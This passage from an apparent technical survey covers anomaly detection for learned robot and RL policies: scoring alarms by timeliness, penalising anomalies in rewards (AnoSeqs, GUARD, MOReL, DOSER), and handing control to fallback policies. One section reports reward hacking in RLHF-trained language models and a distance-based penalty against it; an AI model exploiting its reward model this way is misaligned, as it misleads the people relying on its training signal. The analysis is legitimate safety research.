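This measure distinguished detectors with nearly the same AUROC. In the sphere test, all three had AUROCs of 0.97 or 0.98, but the nearest-neighbour and LSTM detectors often raised their first alarm after the sphere had fallen. The AUROC counts every step of a changed episode as anomalous, so a detector can score highly by flagging the steps after the fall.

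The buffer size needed depends on the fallback policy. The researchers used the simplest one, which is to stop moving the arm. They replayed each dangerous episode from the same starting conditions to find the last moment when stopping would prevent the drop. They froze the arm one step before the drop in the first replay, two steps before in the second, and so on until the drop no longer happened.

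Suppose a box falls at step 40. Freezing the arm at step 24 would keep the box safe, but freezing it at any step from 25 to 39 would be too late because the box is already slipping. An alarm at step 30 would therefore give ten steps of warning but come too late to prevent the fall. In the experiment, the average buffer needed before a fall ranged from 9.9 steps for the box near the edge to 20.2 steps for the moving box.

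In the moving-box test, freezing the arm could prevent only 27 of the 68 drops, no matter how early it froze, probably because a frozen arm does not stop a box that is sliding towards the edge of the table. A better detector would not have prevented the other 41 drops, but a fallback that blocked the box's path might have.

How quickly a monitor must raise an alarm also depends on the type of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor, Sentinel, that checks separately for erratic behaviour and for a robot that acts consistently but makes no progress. Erratic behaviour needs a fast alarm, while a stalled robot needs no immediate intervention. A single target for detection delay would therefore be too loose for erratic behaviour or stricter than necessary for stalling.

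### Timely alarms and false alarms

The researchers then rescored the detectors, counting an alarm as a true positive only if it came before the last useful moment. They set each threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from separate normal episodes. Each cell below gives the rates for the nearest-neighbour detector, the LSTM and PEDM, in that order.

| Change | Preventable drops | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
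|---|---|---|---|
| Big box | 51 of 52 | 0.83 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
| Heavy box | 30 of 30 | 0.10 / 0.13 / 0.43 | 0.40 / 0.54 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 32 of 36 | 0.58 / 0.69 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.97 / 0.98 |
| Box position | 11 of 12 | 0.92 / 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.86 / 0.70 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 27 of 68 | 0.18 / 0.32 / 0.29 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Average | | 0.52 / 0.55 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.81 |

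The heavy box was the hardest change to detect in time. The arm's observations include positions and movements but not weight, so the box looks normal until the gripper tries to lift it.

The paper doesn't state the denominator for its true-positive rates, but it can be inferred from the rounded figures. For the moving box, 12, 22 and 20 timely alarms out of 68 drops give exactly the reported rates, whereas no whole number out of the 27 preventable drops gives 0.32. The denominator therefore includes drops that no alarm could have prevented, so no detector could have scored above 27/68, or 0.40, in that test. Counting only preventable drops raises the three averages to about 0.61, 0.68 and 0.78.

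The false-positive rates are consistent with dividing the number of false alarms by the number of changed episodes without a dangerous drop. For the heavy box, 28, 38 and 39 false alarms out of 70 give the reported figures. The 100 episodes from the original simulator are left out, so every false alarm in the table comes from an anomalous episode. A perfect novelty detector would flag all of these episodes and have a false-positive rate of 1. The rates of 0.81 to 0.85 show that the detectors couldn't pick out the dangerous anomalies, but they don't estimate how often an alarm would sound in normal operation.

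In the heavy-box test, PEDM raised a timely alarm in 13 of the 30 episodes with a dangerous drop, and a late alarm or no alarm in the other 17. It also raised 39 false alarms in the 70 harmless episodes, or three for every timely alarm. Freezing the arm at the first step in a randomly chosen 56% of episodes would also produce about 39 false alarms, but it would prevent about 17 drops instead of 13.

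The comparison is somewhat unfair to PEDM, which has no evidence until the arm touches the box. The scoring is also uneven, since a late alarm counts as a miss in a dangerous episode but seems to count as a false alarm in a harmless one. Still, the arm's operator would have been no safer with the detector than with the random stops.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one task, one trained policy and five changes, most of them drastic. Some of the counts are small, and the nearest-neighbour detector's lead over PEDM on box position, 0.92 against 0.75, is a difference of two episodes. The proportion of harmless anomalies also depends on which changes the researchers chose. Novelty would have looked like a better guide to danger if they had tested only big boxes than if they had tested only boxes near the edge.

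The backward replay is exact because the simulator is deterministic. On a real robot, the same intervention might prevent a drop on one attempt and not on the next. Designers would then have to estimate the probability that intervening at a given step would prevent harm, and decide how low that probability can fall before an alarm counts as too late.

The true-positive rates also depend on the fallback, which here is freezing the arm, as well as on the detector. A fallback that lowered the box gently to the table might need less warning, and one that took several steps to start would need more. A different fallback could therefore change which detector does best, even if the detectors' scores stayed the same.

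### Scoring detectors by failed tasks

Later studies of robot policies have used more episodes but labeled them more crudely, by whether the robot completed its task. The policies in the two studies below learned by imitating demonstrations, not from reward, but the detectors work in much the same way.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, a method that fits a score to successful runs only and sets a conformal threshold that varies during a run. They compared nine scores on four simulated tasks and two tasks with real robot arms, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. To create unusual conditions, they moved a camera up by 10 centimetres partway through the simulated runs. In the folding task they crumpled the towel and added a spatula, and in the spill task they used a towel of a new colour.

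Policies often succeeded in unfamiliar conditions and failed in familiar ones. After the camera moved, one policy still put a can in its bin in 84% of 2,000 runs. Under unchanged conditions, a policy of the same type failed to assemble a frame and hang a tool on it in 23% of 1,000 runs.

The best score in each setting had a balanced accuracy that averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots, but a designer would not know in advance which score would be best. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, so guessing gives 50%. The most consistent score, logpZO, came from a network that learns to turn normal observations into standard bell-curve noise. An observation that the network maps far from the centre of the curve gets a high score.

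On the real robots, detectors with thresholds set on familiar runs sometimes flagged nearly every successful run under changed conditions. Calibrating the thresholds on successful runs in the changed conditions worked better, but someone must first notice the change and collect those runs. Xu and colleagues add that many of the flagged successes were slow or jerky and perhaps should have counted as failures. If so, some of the false alarms arose because the success label was too coarse.

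Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, start from the observation that a policy can often cope with something new. Their method, FIPER, raises an alarm only if the robot's recent observations are unusual and the policy is also uncertain what to do. It measures novelty by random network distillation, applied to the policy's internal summary of the camera images. For uncertainty, it samples a batch of possible actions, sorts them into bins and computes their *entropy*:

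$$-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

where *p<sub>c</sub>* is the share of the actions in bin *c*. Entropy suits a robot that has several good options. Suppose half the sampled actions steer to −1, left of an obstacle, and half to +1, right of it. Their variance is 1 and their entropy is 1 bit. If the actions are instead spread evenly over eight positions from −1 to 1, some of them run into the obstacle. The variance falls to 0.43, but the entropy rises to 3 bits.

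Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones. It flagged 92% of failed runs and 35% of successful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 78%. Detectors that used novelty alone did worse. Random network distillation flagged 89% of failures and 55% of successes, while logpZO flagged 55% of failures and 16% of successes. A detector that measured distance to clusters of normal observations flagged 99% of failures but also 76% of successes.

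The researchers ran the simulated tasks under both familiar and changed conditions, so the published success rates are enough to calculate how well a perfect novelty detector would have done on those tasks. The counts for the last task are approximate.

| Task | Familiar, success | Unusual, success | Familiar, failure | Unusual, failure | Balanced accuracy of perfect novelty detector | Balanced accuracy of FIPER |
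|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 89 | 171 | 11 | 129 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Stacking blocks | 120 | 216 | 80 | 384 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pushing a T-shape | 60 | 44 | 90 | 106 | 0.56 | 0.71 |

Knowing which runs the researchers had changed would have predicted failure only slightly better than guessing. On the T-shape task, the policy failed in 60% of familiar runs, so almost half of all failures began normally. A graded score can do better, because a failing run may drift into unusual states even if it began normally.

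FIPER's results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose each method's window length and threshold type based on its performance on the test tasks. The threshold they chose for FIPER also lacks the conformal guarantee on false alarms. A version with the guarantee raised no alarm in 84% of successful episodes but caught only 72% of failures. Its alarms also came later, on average 47% of the way through the maximum episode length instead of 30%.

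Neither study measured the last moment at which an alarm would still be useful. An alarm 30% of the way through an episode may be early for a robot that will fail by running out of time, but late for one that has already knocked a block off the table. Long runs can also distort the results, much as the step number did in comparisons within a flight. Römer and colleagues found that adding up scores over a whole run improved accuracy mainly because failed runs last longer, and that the alarms then came very late.

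Task failure is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the researchers had scored the arm with the heavy box by whether it completed the task, at least 12 dangerous drops would have counted as successes.

### What a false alarm costs

One defence of anomaly detection is that false alarms don't matter much if responding to them causes little disruption. A car that slows down for a harmless oddity loses a few seconds. In Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, alarms trigger recovery behaviours, and robots with this system completed more of their tasks in environments with anomalies. A detector used this way can be useful even if it often reacts to something harmless.

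Römer and colleagues point out that the tradeoff between early warnings and false alarms depends on the job. During surgery, an early warning may justify many false alarms. In a warehouse, a misplaced object is often harmless, but a person still has to check every alarm.

However, severe harm doesn't by itself justify using the detector. Suppose a dangerous drop is ten times as bad as an unnecessary stop. In the heavy-box test, PEDM's 13 timely alarms prevent harm equal to 130 unnecessary stops, and its false alarms cause 39, for a net benefit of 91. Switching the arm off for all 100 episodes would prevent all 30 drops, equal to 300 unnecessary stops, and cause 70, for a net benefit of 230. If every box is heavy and drops are that harmful, the arm should not be used.

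The detector can become useful when heavy boxes are rare. If they make up 100 of 1,000 episodes and PEDM also raises false alarms in 5% of the 900 normal ones, it causes 84 unnecessary stops in total, fewer than the 130 that its timely alarms are worth. Switching the arm off would now cause 970 unnecessary stops for a benefit worth 300. But if PEDM raised false alarms in 40% of normal episodes, it would cause 399 unnecessary stops and do more harm than good. A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal steps could produce a rate that high in 50-step episodes if the steps were independent. Whether PEDM does more good than harm therefore depends largely on how often it raises false alarms in normal operation, which the published false-positive rates for the arm do not measure.

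## Penalising anomalies in the reward

An alarm can intervene only after the policy has started to go wrong. Designers can also use the anomaly score earlier, during training, by subtracting it from the reward so that the agent learns to stay away from unfamiliar situations. If *r* is the original reward at a step and η the anomaly score, the penalised reward is

$$r'_t = r_t - \beta \eta_t$$

The *penalty weight* β sets how many points of reward one unit of anomaly costs.

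### An anomaly at a fixed price

Suppose a delivery robot can take its normal route, which earns a total reward of 8 and has an anomaly score of zero throughout. It can also take a shortcut through a yard, which earns 10 but has a score of 0.05 on each of four steps. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut is worth 10 − 0.2β.

| Penalty weight β | Normal route | Shortcut | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
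| 0 | 8 | 10 | Shortcut |
| 5 | 8 | 9 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | Tie |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | Normal route |

The normal route scores higher than the shortcut once the weight β exceeds 10, but a larger reward for the shortcut can reverse this. At β = 20, a shortcut worth 13 still scores 9 after the penalty, which is more than the normal route's 8. In general, the robot takes the shortcut whenever its reward exceeds 8 + 0.2β, so no finite weight rules it out at every reward. The penalty is also the same whether the yard is empty or full of forklifts, if the detector gives both the same score.

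Designers can't solve this by making β very large, because normal behaviour rarely scores exactly zero. If the scores on the normal route add up to 0.1, at β = 100 that route is worth −2 and the shortcut −10. A robot that never leaves the depot gets 0, so it learns to stay there.

Penalties at every step can also make a quick disaster score higher than a slow recovery. A gust might throw the lunar lander into an unfamiliar tilt, where the penalty is 5 points per step. A careful recovery that takes 50 steps and ends in a safe landing scores −250 + 100 = −150. Crashing at once scores −100 and ends the episode, so an agent that maximises the penalised reward will crash.

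### Setting a limit instead

Designers can instead set a limit *d* on the total anomaly score and let the agent maximise the original reward within it:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \eta_t\right] \le d$$

With *d* = 0.1, a robot that always takes the same route can't choose the shortcut, whose scores add up to 0.2, no matter how many points the shortcut is worth. However, the limit applies to the average over many trips, so a robot that takes the shortcut on half its trips has an average total of 0.1 and stays within the limit. To rule out the shortcut altogether, the designer has to apply the limit to each trip's total.

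A common way to train under such a limit is the *Lagrangian* method, which treats the penalty weight as a quantity to learn. After each round of training, the algorithm updates the weight λ by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(\text{average total score} - d)\big)$$

where α is a step size. If α = 5 and the robot takes the shortcut, the excess is 0.1 and the weight rises by 0.5 per round. Starting from zero, it reaches 10 after twenty rounds. Above 10 the robot switches to the normal route, the excess becomes negative and the weight falls again. The method has found the tipping point without anyone working it out in advance, though the robot may keep switching routes.

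Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that non-negotiable requirements call for limits like this and that fixed penalties are often the wrong default. One reason is the computation needed to find a suitable penalty weight. In an example where a neural network had to lose half its connections, the search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can do it in one. They add that a relaxed requirement is easier to notice when someone raises a stated limit than when someone lowers a penalty weight, which can look like routine tuning.

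Sometimes no fixed weight gives the right answer. Suppose the robot has a third route along the edge of the yard, worth 8.5 with a total score of 0.1. It is the best single route within the limit. It beats the normal route only if β is below 5, and the shortcut only if β is above 15, so no weight makes it the best choice. Ramirez and colleagues prove a similar result for a smooth one-variable problem. The Lagrangian method found the right answer there, but only when updates to the weight were sufficiently damped. Ramirez and colleagues accept fixed penalties for soft preferences, and they warn that a model that meets a limit on its training data may not meet it on new data.

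Limits on anomaly scores are also hard to justify because the units mean little. An engineer can defend a limit of one crash in 10,000 flights, but cannot easily explain why a total reconstruction error of 0.1 should be acceptable and 0.2 should not. A limit on the share of steps that score above the alarm threshold is easier to interpret. But if the threshold is the 95th percentile of normal scores, normal behaviour already exceeds it on about 5% of steps, so a limit below 5% would force the agent to be more typical than its reference data.

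### AnoSeqs

The AnoSeqs method of Kweider and colleagues uses a fixed penalty. In the first phase, an agent trains in a *source* environment, a simulator where crashes do no real damage, and a transformer autoencoder learns to reconstruct the state sequences that pass the researchers' safety checks.

The anomaly score is a weighted sum of the reconstruction errors. If *e<sub>i</sub>* is the error at step *i* of a sequence of *T* states, the formula can be written as

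$$\eta = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i e_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\big(-2/\log(1+e_i)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-2/\log(1+e_j)\big)}$$

Larger errors get more weight, and the difference is overwhelming when the errors are tiny. For a sequence with errors of 0.0009 and 0.0010, the exponents are about −2,223 and −2,001, so practically all the weight goes to the larger error. On this reading, the score is close to the worst error in the sequence, so a single badly reconstructed state can trigger a penalty.

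Kweider and colleagues set the threshold θ at the 95th percentile of the errors on safe source sequences. In the second phase, an agent trains in the *target* environment with the reward

$$r'_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } \eta_t \le \theta \\ r_t - \beta \eta_t & \text{if } \eta_t > \theta \end{cases}$$

The threshold leaves most normal behaviour unpenalised, which makes the agent less likely to stay still. It also creates a jump in the penalty. In the task with a four-legged robot, θ was 0.00089 and β was 100, so the penalty rose from zero to about 0.09 points per step as the score crossed the threshold.

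The target environment is meant to be one where failures are expensive, such as a real road, though all three in the experiments were simulated. In *Ant Run*, the four-legged robot earns reward for running along an avenue and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. In *Point Goal*, a simple moving point has to reach a goal without entering hazards. In *MetaDrive*, a car has to reach landmarks without hitting other vehicles or leaving the road. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, TD3, without the anomaly penalty. After training, the researchers ran 100 tests and reported these means and standard deviations per episode:

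| Task | Cost, TD3 | Cost, AnoSeqs | Reward, TD3 | Reward, AnoSeqs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Run | 470.95 ± 5.38 | 417.59 ± 5.77 | 1430.98 ± 11.77 | 1189.09 ± 5.97 |
| Point Goal | 53.11 ± 19.06 | 52.90 ± 17.09 | 27.51 ± 0.48 | 27.22 ± 0.77 |
| MetaDrive | 19.67 ± 3.69 | 15.33 ± 3.41 | 0.84 ± 0.07 | 0.80 ± 0.08 |

Penalising anomalies worked best in driving, where it reduced cost by 22% and reward by about 5%. On Point Goal, the costs differ by 0.21. The standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 if the 100 tests were independent, so there is no measurable gain.

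On Ant Run, cost fell by 11% but reward fell by 17%, so the cost per point of reward rose slightly, from 0.33 to 0.35. Since the robot earns reward by running and incurs cost by running too fast, running less would reduce both. The penalty may have made the robot more cautious in general without teaching it which movements break the speed limit.

The paper's text makes stronger claims than this table supports. It says AnoSeqs increased the driving reward, but the final average is lower, at 0.80 against 0.84. It also says AnoSeqs balanced reward and cost better than three other safety methods: a Lagrangian method, a method that switches to a recovery policy, and a method that penalises costs directly. The paper supports that comparison only with learning curves, without final figures or spreads for the other methods. Even in those curves, the Lagrangian method had the lowest cost on Ant Run,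 though also a low return.

The standard deviations probably describe variation between tests of trained agents, not between training runs. An agent trained from a different random start could have had a different average cost.

In the driving task, the ordinary reward already penalises costly actions, so the anomaly score supplemented an existing safety signal. AnoSeqs still learns by trial and error in the target environment, so the agent has to enter penalised situations before it can learn to avoid them. However, the learning curves show that it incurred less cost than TD3 during training.

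### Anticipating anomalies with GUARD

A penalty on the current state comes too late if the mistake happened several steps earlier. The standard remedy in reinforcement learning is a value function, which estimates the whole discounted return that follows an action. If the reward includes an anomaly penalty, this estimate includes future penalties as well as future rewards. AnoSeqs uses TD3, which learns such a function, so it already takes future penalties into account to some extent.

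*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robot hands whose policies learned from demonstrations. These policies use *flow matching*, which turns random numbers into an action in a series of small steps. GUARD leaves the policy unchanged and nudges each step towards actions with a higher estimated value.

Their detector learns from the same demonstrations as the policy. It uses logpZO, the score from FAIL-Detect. GUARD gives each action the score *U* of the state that follows it, takes the logarithm and standardises the result. It standardises the task reward in the same way and adds the two:

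$$\tilde r_t = -\frac{\log U(s_{t+1}) - \mu_U}{\sigma_U} + \frac{r_t - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

The means μ and standard deviations σ come from recorded runs of the unsteered policy. The formula has no penalty weight to tune, but its trade-off between reward and anomaly score still depends on how good that policy was. In the simulated tasks the reward is −1 at every step without success and 0 at a successful step. If 1% of recorded steps are successful, σ<sub>r</sub> is about 0.1, and a successful step offsets about 10 standard deviations of anomaly score. If half of them are successful, it offsets only 2.

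Five networks then learn the discounted sum of these rewards. GUARD guides its actions using the networks' average estimate minus half the standard deviation of their estimates, so it also penalises actions they disagree about. Suppose two finger movements both lead to a familiar next state, but one causes the hand to lose its grip on a pen two steps later, when the standardised anomaly score is 3 higher than usual. A detector that looks only at the next state can't distinguish the movements, but with γ = 0.99, their values differ by 0.99² × 3, or about 2.9.

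Gupta and colleagues tested GUARD on four tasks with a simulated hand: moving an object, turning a pen, hammering and opening a door. They repeated the tests with random noise added to the actions.

| Method | What steers the policy | Success, normal | Success, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | Nothing | 60% | 41% |
| Immediate score | Anomaly score of the current state and action | 72% | 52% |
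| Sparse-Q | Value function for task reward only | 66% | 50% |
| DynaGuide | Predicted future states | 75% | 60% |
| GUARD | Value function for task reward and anomaly score | 96% | 80% |

Anticipation explains only part of the gain from 72% to 96%. The immediate score used only the demonstrations, whereas GUARD also learned from the task reward, 800 recorded episodes and another 3,600 episodes of practice. Sparse-Q is the fairer comparison, because it had the same amount of data and the same kind of value function, but no anomaly score. It reached 66% overall. On the door task it succeeded in 21% of episodes, compared with 37% for the unsteered policy and 95% for GUARD. This is good evidence that the anomaly score adds useful information when the task reward is rare. The experiment did not include a value function for the anomaly score alone, so it doesn't show how much GUARD depends on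 combining the score with the task reward.

Successful episodes did not always stay close to the demonstrations. In an object-moving task disturbed by noise, GUARD succeeded in 79% of episodes and the unsteered policy in 45%. Yet GUARD's successful episodes had an average novelty score of 62, measured by random network distillation, against 25 for the unsteered policy. These scores varied widely, but the robot may have completed more tasks by recovering from unfamiliar states.

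### Why prediction error made a poor penalty

On the door task, Gupta and colleagues tested four other anomaly scores in place of logpZO. Success was 95% with logpZO, 91% with disagreement between dynamics models, 90% with reconstruction error and 89% with random network distillation. It was 61% with a dynamics model's prediction error, and the results varied much more between runs. Yet PEDM, which also uses prediction error, had the highest average AUROC in OOD-RL-Bench.

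Gupta and colleagues suggest that prediction error mixes up inaccuracy in the model with real anomalies. This explanation is plausible. In fault detection, somebody changes the physics, and a larger prediction error is direct evidence of the change. In ordinary training, the physics stays the same, so δ is zero and the expected squared error, σ² + (δ + *b*)², reduces to σ² + *b*², which contains only the randomness of the outcome and the flaws of the model.

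A penalty on those two terms teaches the hand to avoid whatever is hard to predict, including the contact it needs to open a door. A hand that hangs motionless in an odd position is very predictable, even if no demonstration contains that position. The score also has to be more reliable when it is used in the reward than when it is used for detection. A detector only has to rank the situations it meets, whereas an agent maximising reward searches for situations with low penalties, including those where the score is wrong.

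The comparison covers one task, so it doesn't establish a general ranking. Even with prediction error, the success rate was higher than Sparse-Q's 21%. The high score for disagreement between models is also informative, because disagreement uses the same kind of dynamics model as prediction error but leaves out most of the randomness in the outcome.

### A failure on a real robot hand

Gupta and colleagues also trained GUARD in simulation to handle a screwdriver and then ran it on a real hand, with 20 trials per method.

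| Task | Success, unsteered | Success, GUARD | Drops, unsteered | Drops, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating the screwdriver | 20% | 60% | 80% | 25% |
| Turning it upright, palm down | 70% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
| Turning it upright, palm up | 30% | 10% | 5% | 20% |

With the palm up, GUARD reduced successful trials from six to two and increased drops from one to four. These counts are small, and if the two methods were equally good, a gap in success at least this large would still occur about 24% of the time. But Gupta and colleagues identified a likely cause. The real screwdriver often rotated partway through the movement, which rarely happened in the simulator, so the value function had little training data on what would follow.

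The anomaly score did not reflect the problem. Its average was 0.02 with GUARD and 0.01 without, both lower than in the other two tasks. However, Gupta and colleagues measured it on successful episodes, and with GUARD there were only two, so the average excludes the 18 failures. Penalising anomalies during training does not guarantee good behaviour in situations that never arose in training, which is when a designer most needs a safety signal.

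### MOReL and its halting state

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from recorded data, which removes the risk of trial and error during training but also means the agent can't check its guesses. If it learns a dynamics model from the recordings and plans with it, it may choose actions that look excellent only because the model's predictions about them are wrong.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, dealt with this by making unfamiliar territory a dead end. They trained four dynamics models on the recorded data and measured the largest disagreement between any two of them:

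$$\text{disc}(s, a) = \max_{i,j} \big\| f_i(s,a) - f_j(s,a) \big\|$$

If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the detector marks that combination of state and action as unknown. In the planning model, taking that action in that state sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step. An ordinary planning algorithm then looks for the best policy in this altered model.

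The total penalty in HALT is κ/(1 − γ), which is 100κ when γ = 0.99. Since the penalty never stops, the agent can't escape it by ending the episode early, as the lander did by crashing. A reward that comes after an anomaly can't offset the penalty either. If the detector marks the first step of the delivery robot's shortcut as unknown, the planned route ends in HALT before the robot collects the 10 points, so raising the reward to 1,000 points wouldn't make the shortcut more attractive. A large enough reward before the unknown step could still outweigh the penalty.

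Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in the altered model can't be much higher than its real value. If the learned starting conditions are correct, rewards lie between −*R*<sub>max</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub>, and κ = *R*<sub>max</sub>, then

$$J_{\text{model}}(\pi) \le J_{\text{real}}(\pi) + \frac{2 \gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \alpha$$

where α is the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for anything the detector marks as known. With γ = 0.99, the last term is 19,800 α*R*<sub>max</sub>. Real values can differ by at most 200*R*<sub>max</sub>, so the guarantee is empty unless α is below about 0.01. The proof also assumes a detector that can guarantee this accuracy, which disagreement between networks can't do, because they may all make the same mistake.

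The method still worked well in practice, with the best result on 12 of 20 combinations of simulated robots and datasets. The next best method led on 5. Without the halting state, planning with the learned model also worked well at first, but on three of the four robots performance could collapse after a few hundred steps of policy improvement. The anomaly score in MOReL therefore has a narrower purpose than in AnoSeqs. It marks places where the agent's estimate of its reward is unreliable, and the tests did not measure whether those places were dangerous.

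### Offline methods today

*Pessimism*, the practice of assuming the worst where data are scarce, is still a central principle of offline reinforcement learning, according to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says it usually means subtracting a penalty proportional to the uncertainty of each estimate, and acknowledges that the resulting policy avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. When states and actions can be counted, the penalty can depend on how often each pair occurs in the data, as in the pessimistic Q-learning algorithm that *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that pessimism helps because the data then have to cover only a good policy rather than every policy.

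Many current methods do not use a dynamics model. Some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, for example by adding a term that rewards imitation. Others lower the estimated value of actions outside the data. Both approaches can suppress unfamiliar actions that would have been improvements, and some recent methods try to distinguish these from harmful ones.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents DOSER, a method that adds noise to an action and measures how well a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise, restores it. If the restoration error exceeds a given percentile of the errors on the recorded data, DOSER treats the action as unfamiliar and predicts the state it would lead to. If that state is also unfamiliar, or has a lower estimated value than the state after the best familiar action, DOSER pushes the action's value down towards the theoretical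 minimum. Other unfamiliar actions receive a bonus.

DOSER averaged 93.2 on nine simulated movement tasks, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The best earlier method in the comparison averaged 93.0, and two widely used older methods, CQL and TD3+BC, averaged 77.6 and 75.3. A version of DOSER that penalised every unfamiliar action averaged 91.6, so selective penalties added only 1.6 points, and most of DOSER's lead over the older methods had other causes. DOSER chooses which unfamiliar actions to penalise by using a learned model to predict their results, but these are the actions the model has the least data on. Wang and colleagues list this dependence on the model as a limitation.

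### Penalising unusual answers from a language model

Developers of language models face a similar problem when they train a model on human preferences. They first train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. After enough training, the language model may produce answers that score highly but aren't good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. To guard against this, developers usually penalise the language model when the probabilities it assigns to words differ from those assigned by an earlier version of the model.

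Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, penalised unusual answers instead of unusual word probabilities. They trained a reward model whose internal summary of an answer keeps information relevant to human preferences and discards the rest. They subtracted from the predicted reward a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance between an answer's summary and those of answers from the earlier model. Across four language models, answers that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay much further from the average than other answers. They also compared the new penalty with the usual one by training Llama2-7B with each, using the same reward model. On prompts about helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the answers from the model trained with the new penalty in 57% of comparisons and those from the other model in 13%. On prompts about harmlessness, the figures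 were 30% and 24%. The remaining comparisons were ties.

GPT-4 both labelled the hacked answers and judged the comparisons, so any bias it has could affect both results. The hacked answers also did not stand out in a standard reward model's internal representations. Bad answers were farther from normal ones only after Miao and colleagues used human preferences to decide which differences between answers should count.

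## Handing over control after an alarm

Changing the reward means retraining the agent, and the new policy can still fail in situations it never met in training, as GUARD did with the real screwdriver. Designers can instead leave the policy alone and overrule it while it runs. When the anomaly score crosses a threshold, a *fallback policy* takes over, which may be a simpler controller or a person. If π is the agent's policy and π<sub>F</sub> the fallback, the switching rule is

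$$a_t = \begin{cases} \pi(s_t) & \text{if } \eta_t \le \theta \\ \pi_F(s_t) & \text{if } \eta_t > \theta \end{cases}$$

The handover rule does not depend on reward, so an alarm triggers the handover no matter how much reward a shortcut would earn. Safety then depends on whether the alarm comes in time and on what the fallback does after it takes control.

Control engineers have similar schemes that don't use anomaly detection, and *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) compares several. In *Simplex*, a monitor switches from an untrusted controller to a certified backup, while in *shielding*, the monitor rejects or replaces individual actions. Both can guarantee that a system meets a formal safety specification, but designers have to write the specification and supply either a certified backup or a model of the environment. With an anomaly detector, they can build the switch without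 describing what is dangerous, but a low anomaly score doesn't prove that the next action is safe.

### Choosing a fallback

The simplest fallback is to stop. A warehouse robot that moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared comes to rest in about 1.1 metres. It can then wait there until somebody comes, though it may be in danger if it stops in the path of a forklift. An aircraft in flight can't stop, because its wings hold it up only while it moves through the air, so its fallback has to keep it flying. On the ground, it can brake to a halt unless it is going too fast on its take-off run to stop before the runway ends.

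How a robot can stop safely also depends on what it is carrying. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a robot that is carrying a mug and could set it down if there is a suitable surface and a clear path to it. The survey adds that a safe stop doesn't ensure that the robot can finish its task.

Slowing down after an alarm is less disruptive than handing over control. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) describes an agent that avoids pedestrians and becomes more cautious when its observations of them are novel. In simulation, it avoided them more safely than an agent that ignored its uncertainty.

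The fallback can also steer the agent back towards familiar states, as when a lander levels out after an unusual tilt. This works for a gust of wind but not for a change in gravity, which affects the lander just as much in familiar states.

Where engineers understand the physics well, they can fall back on a conventional controller. In *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), a learned policy runs a local power network and hands over when its epistemic uncertainty is high. The fallback solves an optimisation problem that includes the limits of the network and its devices. To set the threshold, the researchers compared the learned policy with a reference policy on held-out data and marked the states from which the learned policy went on to do worse by more than a set margin. If there are 200 such states and the designers accept missing 5% of them,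 the threshold goes just above the tenth-lowest uncertainty score among them. This method needs a reference policy good enough to expose the learned policy's mistakes, and it does not limit needless handovers.

A person can handle problems nobody planned for but needs time to understand the scene, so the robot needs another safe fallback while it waits.

### Whether the fallback can still succeed

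*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes three sets of states. The *safe set* contains every state that breaks no safety limit. The *recoverable set* contains the states from which the fallback can recover the system while keeping it in the safe set. The *trigger set* contains the states in which the monitor raises no alarm, and it must lie inside the recoverable set. Otherwise, some alarms come too late for the fallback to recover the system.

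Suppose a lander is falling at speed *v* and its engine can slow it by *b* metres per second every second. It needs a height of at least *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. At 8 metres per second with *b* = 2, that is 16 metres. At a height of 12 metres the craft is still intact, but no fallback can save it. If the alarm comes *d* seconds after the fault and the craft keeps falling at the same speed until then, the height it needs when the fault begins is

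$$h \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + vd$$

A delay of one second raises the requirement from 16 to 24 metres.

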